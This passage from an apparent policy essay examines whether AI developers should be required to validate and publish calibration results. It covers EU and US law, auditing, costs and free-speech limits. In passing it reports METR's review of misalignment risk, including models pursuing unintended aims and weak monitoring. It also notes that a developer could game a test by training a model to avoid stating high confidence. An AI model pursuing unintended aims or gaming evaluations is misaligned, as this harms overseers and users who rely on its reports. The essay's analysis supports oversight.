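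States have since sued OpenAI on broader grounds. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Iowa alleges ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, among other harms. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General, 2026) reports that California alleged in November that the company had misled the public and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards. These allegations concern what the models do and how OpenAI tests them, not an advertised error rate. A published calibration table would give an attorney general a more specific claim to check.

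### A good average can hide a bad subject

Workado's customers saw one accuracy figure for a tool that worked badly on the kind of text many of them had. A calibration score can be correct and still mislead in the same way. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and states 90% confidence each time.

| Subject | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Accuracy minus confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
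| Programming | 500 | 460 | 92% | +2 points |
| General knowledge | 400 | 368 | 92% | +2 points |
| Medicine | 100 | 72 | 72% | −18 points |
| All subjects | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 0 |

The model's overall ECE is zero because slight underconfidence on 900 answers cancels out serious overconfidence on the other 100. A clinic that relied on this score would expect 10 wrong answers in every 100 but get 28. If its policy was to have a nurse check every answer whenever the error rate exceeded 20%, it would check none. A reassuring average can therefore be worse than no figure, because without one the clinic might have tested the model on its own questions first.

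Measuring the gap in each subject and then averaging gives 0.036 instead of zero. That still looks good, because medicine makes up only a tenth of the test. A developer could lower it further by adding programming questions, without changing the model. The clinic needs the row for medicine, and preferably separate rows for drug doses, test results and whatever else it asks about.

Reporting calibration by subject requires more test questions than reporting one overall figure. If a developer tests dozens of subjects, a few will look miscalibrated by chance, and small samples will miss some real gaps between confidence and accuracy. A useful table would give the number of questions and the margin of error for each subject, and mark any subject with too few questions to support a conclusion. Otherwise a clinic could mistake a lack of data on pediatrics for evidence that the model is safe to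 use there.

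## What AI law requires now, and the arguments over a calibration duty

None of the main AI laws in the EU or the United States requires a developer to give the clinic such a table. The EU's AI Act comes closest, because it makes companies declare how accurate some AI systems are. But that duty falls on whoever sells the finished system, and a frontier developer often supplies only the language model inside it. Three American states regulate frontier developers directly, but mainly to prevent catastrophes.

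### Accuracy figures for high-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act has detailed rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help employers choose between applicants or help banks decide whether a customer is creditworthy. The European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, and their instructions must state that level and the metrics used. The article doesn't mention calibration, so a company could comply by stating that its system is right 90% of the time.

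Article 13, in the Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, is a better basis for requiring calibration. It requires a system's instructions to include, where applicable, information that enables users to interpret the system's output. Suppose a recruitment tool reports 90% confidence that an applicant has the required experience. An employer can't interpret that number without knowing how often the tool is right when it reports 90%. Recital 74, in the Act's preamble, adds slight support by referring to "performance metrics" in general, though a recital only guides how courts read the law. A regulator could reasonably conclude that a system that displays its confidence needs a calibration figure, but the argument is much weaker for a system that doesn't display it.

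These rules will apply from December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. The EU postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late, according to its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

The standards may matter more for calibration than the articles do, because the law presumes that a company following an official standard complies with the requirements that standard covers. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have since published one standard, on quality management. The rest are unfinished, so there is still time to put a calibration test into the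 standard on accuracy. The drafters could start from an existing international specification for measuring how well AI systems classify things, which the appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* cites.

### What developers must document about general-purpose models

Article 53 of the AI Act, which Better Regulation reproduces, requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they tested a model and what they found, and to give this documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request. For the most capable models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk", artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* also requires a detailed description of the evaluation criteria, metrics and results. A developer that measured calibration would presumably have to include the results. But the annex doesn't require anyone to measure calibration. The AI Office must also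 respect trade secrets, so the public might never see the results.

Companies that build on a model are entitled to less. SpringLex's *Annex XII* (2024) lists the minimum the developer must tell them, including the model's intended tasks, how it interacts with other software, and its license. The list also covers input formats, maximum input size, and information about the training and testing data, but not test results. A company could therefore have to declare the accuracy of its recruitment tool without having seen the developer's accuracy results for the underlying model.

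Article 53 does contain a more general duty to give these companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. Serious overconfidence is a limitation by any ordinary reading, so this is probably the best basis in the Act for a duty to disclose calibration to deployers. The Commission could confirm this in guidance without changing the law. For now, a developer can supply everything on the list and argue that it has met the duty.

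*Article 55* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) also requires developers to evaluate the most capable models, but for the purpose of finding and reducing systemic risks. Developers can show compliance by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its safety chapter always requires an assessment of four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also lists a tendency to "hallucinate" and a lack of reliability as possible sources of systemic risk. A developer that follows the Code therefore has to consider whether false answers could contribute to systemic risk, but doesn't have to measure how often answers given with 90% confidence are correct.

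Parts of the Code would suit a calibration duty well. Tests must be reproducible, and their results must hold outside the laboratory. Evaluation teams should get suitable access to the model, including, where appropriate, the raw outputs from which they could calculate token probabilities. The Code suggests that 20 working days or more is enough time for most evaluations. Developers must also give the AI Office at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more on request, so the Office can interpret the results itself.

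The Code has a rule that resembles backtesting, but it applies to developers' assessments of their models rather than to the models' confidence in their own answers. Developers must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk and leave a safety margin when they decide whether it is acceptable. The size of the margin should depend partly on the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A developer that had repeatedly underestimated its models' abilities would need a larger margin, much as a bank with poor default data must make its estimates more conservative.

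The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Models released before August 2025 have another year to comply. The Commission hasn't yet asked for technical standards for general-purpose models, as European Parliament Research notes, so for now the Code is the main guide to what regulators expect.

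### American state laws and federal guidance

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to release a report with each new frontier model. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The risk of a model misleading thousands of patients in separate conversations would not meet that definition. SB 53 also prohibits false statements about catastrophic risk, but ordinary consumer law would normally cover a misleading calibration figure, as in the Pieces case.

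New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers's "New York RAISE Act" (2026). The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of such a company's revenue. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (2026).

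None of the three laws includes calibration among its core duties. But California requires a public report for each new model, and Illinois requires a yearly audit. A legislature could add a calibration table to the report and have the auditor check it.

The federal government has no equivalent statute. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes voluntary technical standards. Its *Generative AI Profile* (2024) lists "confabulation" among the risks of generative AI and defines it as false content that a system states confidently. In January 2026, NIST published a draft guide to automated benchmark tests of language models, which covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. A developer could follow that guide when testing calibration, but NIST can't require the test.

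| Rule | Status | Calibration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Could be read in if the system displays its confidence |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | Could be read in as a limitation to disclose to deployers |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, since 2025 | Could be read in, but only as it bears on systemic risk |
| California, SB 53 | In force | Absent |
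| New York, RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Absent |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From January 2027, audits from 2028 | Absent |
| NIST guidance | Voluntary | Developers could apply its testing advice |

### Who could challenge a developer's figures

The old bank guidance set conditions for a reviewer's incentives, competence and influence. A recent review of Anthropic shows how far an outside organization can meet them at a frontier developer, although the review covered catastrophic risk, not calibration.

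METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its "Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report" in October 2026. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was little risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. METR thought this was probably true, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and gave less weight to Anthropic's training and safeguards. But it called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one.

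METR was clearly competent to review the report and independent enough to criticize it in public. It also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reviewer of a calibration table could likewise form too favorable an impression if they couldn't see the test questions, the refusals and the results the developer had left out.

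METR has much less influence than a bank supervisor. It can embarrass Anthropic, but it can't delay a release or order another test. A calibration review would also need different skills, because reviewers would have to grade answers about tax law and drug doses as well as check the statistics.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose turning this kind of review into a profession. Auditors would see confidential information, verify developers' claims about safety and security, and publish their conclusions. The first of four assurance levels matches the best current practice and would be the baseline for frontier AI. The second, a near-term goal for the leading developers, would give auditors more access and rely less on what the company says. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the upper two levels aren't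 feasible yet.

The proposal concerns safety and security, but one of its four categories of risk is unintended behavior, including harm from an "unreliable performance profile". Calibration could fit there. It would also be one of the easier things to audit, because an outsider can test stated confidence through the ordinary product. A basic check therefore doesn't need the deep access that makes the higher levels difficult. Checking token probabilities, or whether the developer ran ten tests and published the best, would need more access.

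Several of the proposed safeguards address problems that appeared in finance. Auditors would choose their own metrics instead of accepting the company's, which would have helped JPMorgan's reviewers. They would disclose their financial ties, and standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor the way bond issuers could shop for a rating. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse automatically when their key assumptions no longer hold. For calibration, findings would lapse whenever the developer replaced the model or substantially changed its instructions. A separate body, similar to the one that oversees auditors of American public companies, would supervise the auditors.

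Government examiners are the main alternative. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), models them on the Federal Reserve teams that supervise the largest banks. The proposal would let private auditors help later, if enough good ones existed. In the final phase, each developer would choose one auditor for each area of risk, and the government would assign a second that did not owe its appointment to the developer. A large disagreement between the two would be a warning sign.

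### Who wants what

Nobody appears to have proposed a legal duty specifically to validate and disclose calibration. The closest proposals either include a more demanding duty to make models truthful or do not include a legal duty.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, want the more demanding duty. Their concern is "careless speech", answers that are plausible, helpful and confident but contain errors, misleading references or bias. They argue that such answers may each do little harm but together threaten science, education and shared knowledge. They find that existing truth duties in EU law are limited and apply only to particular sectors. Their proposed duty draws on obligations in science, education, archives and libraries, and on a German ruling that Google was liable for a defamatory autocomplete suggestion. It would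 require developers to align their models with truth through open, democratic processes.

A calibration duty would address the "confident" part of careless speech but not the errors. Even a perfectly calibrated model could fill a student's essay with mistakes. But a court could much more easily decide whether a developer had published a required table than whether its model was sufficiently truthful. A calibration duty could also conflict with a truthfulness duty, because post-training often makes a model more accurate but less well calibrated.

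Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose making it a convention for developers and researchers to report calibration alongside accuracy. This would avoid most of the legal difficulties, but the practice did not become common after OpenAI published calibration charts in 2023.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) takes a position between these. California's governor asked for the report after vetoing an earlier AI safety bill. The report recommends requiring developers to publish information about their models and enabling outside experts to verify it, an approach it calls "trust but verify". It doesn't endorse a particular law or mention a calibration duty among its principles, but such a duty would fit them well.

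The federal proposals from developers are narrower. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reviews OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint line by line. OpenAI proposes evaluations and public reports on severe risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, with an annual independent audit. The blueprint does not cover fraud, discrimination or everyday harm to consumers. Khan calls leaving these out the most consequential choice in the document, and considers it both defensible, since the severe risks are the ones that could lead to catastrophe, and convenient for a company that sells products to consumers.

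Anthropic published its own framework eight days later. According to Quartz, it covers biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI development. Developers would publish summaries of their test results, an independent evaluator would review them, and the government could block a dangerous release. ARI's list of risks is similar but adds large-scale manipulation. ARI would let the regulator add new areas, so calibration could in theory be added later. It would also require developers to publish evaluation results when they release a model, and those results would be the obvious place for a calibration table.

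These proposals reserve legal compulsion for the worst outcomes and leave ordinary errors to customers, courts and existing regulators, without claiming that calibration is unimportant. Supporters of a calibration duty have to explain why this approach isn't enough.

### Are the metrics ready, and what would testing cost?

One objection to writing a calibration duty into law is that the results depend too heavily on the choice of questions and prompts. Bommasani and colleagues describe AI as lacking a rigorous science of evaluation in general. If a law required a bad metric, developers might spend years optimizing for it.

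This is a good argument against a pass mark for all uses. It is less persuasive against publishing results on short factual questions, forecasts and code with automatic tests, where testers can already define confidence and correctness. Lawmakers also haven't demanded mature metrics elsewhere. Khan points out that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or how far AI is improving itself, yet both are central to OpenAI's proposed evaluations. Calibration on a set of exam questions is far better defined than either.

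Waiting also has a drawback, because researchers can't improve a measure that nobody reports. Bommasani and colleagues recommend policies that generate evidence, and a few years of published tables would show which tests predicted performance in real use. The EU's experience with standards suggests that if a law took effect only after experts agreed on a method, it could be delayed for a long time.

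Testing would cost a large developer fairly little. If it tests 2,000 answers in each of 20 subjects, and each answer takes 2,000 tokens at $25 per million, the tokens cost $2,000.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running the model | 40,000 answers | $2,000 |
| Human checks of automated marking | 4,000 answers at $5 each | $20,000 |
| Independent review | Five people for 20 days at $2,000 a day | $200,000 |

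These prices are invented, and writing new expert questions or testing agents on long tasks could cost several times as much. But the total of $222,000 is less than 0.05% of the $500 million in revenue at which New York's law begins to apply. Nearly all of the total pays for people, so cheaper computing wouldn't reduce it much.

Delay could be more expensive. If a developer had to wait 20 working days for a review before each release, it would lose a month of sales, and customers would wait a month longer for a better model. Regulators may have good reason to require that wait for a model that could help someone build a weapon. For calibration, they could let the developer publish its own results at release and have the independent check follow. Khan also worries that audits become a tollbooth for a startup just as it reaches the frontier. Exempting companies below a revenue threshold would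 help, although a small company's model can mislead people just as badly.

### Compelled speech

In the United States, the First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies publish information. The Supreme Court's most useful precedent for regulators is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). It allows the government to make businesses disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their services, as long as the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose and not too burdensome. Challenges to disclosure laws have had more success when the disclosure touched on a political dispute. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to apply *Zauderer*'s lenient test to notices about abortion that California required pregnancy centers to display. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court sided with X, the social media company,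 against a California law that made platforms report how they defined categories such as hate speech.

A table showing that a model was right on 850 of 1,000 answers given with 95% confidence is much closer to the first case than to the other two, because it is a count and doesn't require the developer to take a political position. The developer could still object that the choice of questions and prompts is controversial among experts. A carefully written law would therefore have the company report the number as the result of a specified test and let it add its own explanation. It would be riskier to make the developer call its own model "overconfident" or describe the harm this might cause, because those are judgments it may sincerely reject.

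A rule about how the model itself expresses doubt would raise a harder free-speech question. If a state required a chatbot to say "I'm not sure" whenever its confidence was below 70%, the state would be dictating the product's words to millions of users. The developer, or a deployer that had chosen a different style, could challenge this as compelled speech under the First Amendment. A minimum standard for calibration might have the same effect indirectly. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects expression, along with the freedom to conduct a business.

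### Deployers, and graver risks

Developers can reasonably say that calibration depends on each customer's instructions and documents, which they don't see in advance. The AI Act partly follows this logic by making the seller of a high-risk system responsible for its declared accuracy.

But deployers face the same limits as a bank's validator, and having each of them repeat the same basic test would be wasteful. If 1,000 companies each marked 2,000 general questions at $2 an answer, they would spend $4 million to learn what the developer could have told them for $4,000. It would be more sensible for the developer to test the model in standard conditions and for each deployer to test it on its own work. The objection supports giving deployers a duty as well, and it limits what anyone should conclude from the developer's number.

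The remaining objection is that evaluators may have more urgent work. Few people can evaluate frontier models, and some of the risks they study could kill many thousands. Khan notes that OpenAI's proposed pre-release evaluation would let a developer go ahead if the government's evaluators missed the deadline, so the evaluation's effectiveness depends on how many staff the government has. METR's doubts about Anthropic's report suggest that even the review of catastrophic risks is still limited. If a calibration law sent hundreds of tables to the same small office, it could do harm by taking time away from that review.

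This argument bears more on who should do the work than on whether it should be done. A calibration review needs statisticians, doctors and lawyers more than weapons experts, and none of them needs a security clearance. A consumer protection agency or an accredited private auditor could handle it. Political attention is harder to divide. Legislators may pass only one AI bill in several years, and a company might welcome a simple duty to publish tables if it replaced stricter rules on dangerous models. To prevent that, a legislature could add calibration to the reports that frontier laws already require, without removing anything from them.

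### From a voluntary template to a minimum standard

The mildest option is a voluntary template, which would require no change in the law. NIST or an industry group could publish a standard table for system cards that lists the exact prompt, the number of answers and the accuracy at each confidence level, refusals, and results by subject. The template would need an organization to maintain it and at least one leading developer willing to adopt it first.

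Large customers could then make the template a condition of purchase. Brundage and colleagues suggest using government purchasing to encourage audits, especially in health and defense, and the same method would work for calibration tables. It would need a contract clause and officials who understand the answers. Developers would probably find it easier to publish one table for everyone than to negotiate one with each buyer. But a company that didn't sell to the government could ignore the requirement.

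The next step is a legal duty to publish calibration results, without an independent check. California could add this to the model reports under SB 53, and the EU could start with guidance on what developers must tell deployers. Khan notes that OpenAI's similar proposal for safety reports doesn't specify which fields a report must contain, how often it is due, where to file it, or who decides whether the company may withhold something. She also suggests filing a complete version with a regulator, who could check what the public version omits. A calibration duty would need to specify all of these details, require the complete filing, and require developers to give new and old models the same test.

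Requiring an independent check would add the most institutions. Someone would have to accredit the auditors, pay them without making them dependent on the developer, and give them questions the developer hadn't seen. The auditors would also need the authority to correct the published table, or at least to print their own figures beside it. The EU Code lets a developer proceed without outside evaluators if it has searched for qualified ones and found none, and a new calibration law might need a similar exception at first. If there were too few auditors, a regulator could check a random sample of the tables each year without telling developers in advance which ones.

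The strictest option is a minimum standard with penalties, which would have to apply to a defined use. For example, a regulator could require that a model sold for medical questions be right at least 85% of the time when it states a confidence of 90% or more. The regulator would test 1,000 such answers and set the cutoff so that a model with a true accuracy of exactly 85% on them would fail only 5% of the time.

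| Test questions | Model fails below | Chance of catching a model that is right 80% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 unrelated questions | 83.1% correct | 99% |
| 50 clusters of 20, correlation 0.2 | 80.9% correct | 63% |

This test is far more powerful than the Basel backtest if the questions are unrelated, but more than a third of the bad models would pass if the questions were drawn from only 50 medical guidelines. A developer could also avoid the test by training its model never to state 90% confidence, so the standard would have to include a proper scoring rule or a minimum number of confident answers.

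The regulator would then have to choose the penalty. A fixed fine of $1 million would mean little to the largest developers. Anthropic's proposal for catastrophic risks ties penalties to global revenue and raises them for repeated violations. Such penalties would be harder to ignore, but they seem excessive for a model that missed a calibration target by two points. Basel's approach of small, published steps would suit doubtful results better. The first step could be a second test on new questions, and the next a warning to customers. A ban on selling the model for that use would come only after repeated failures.
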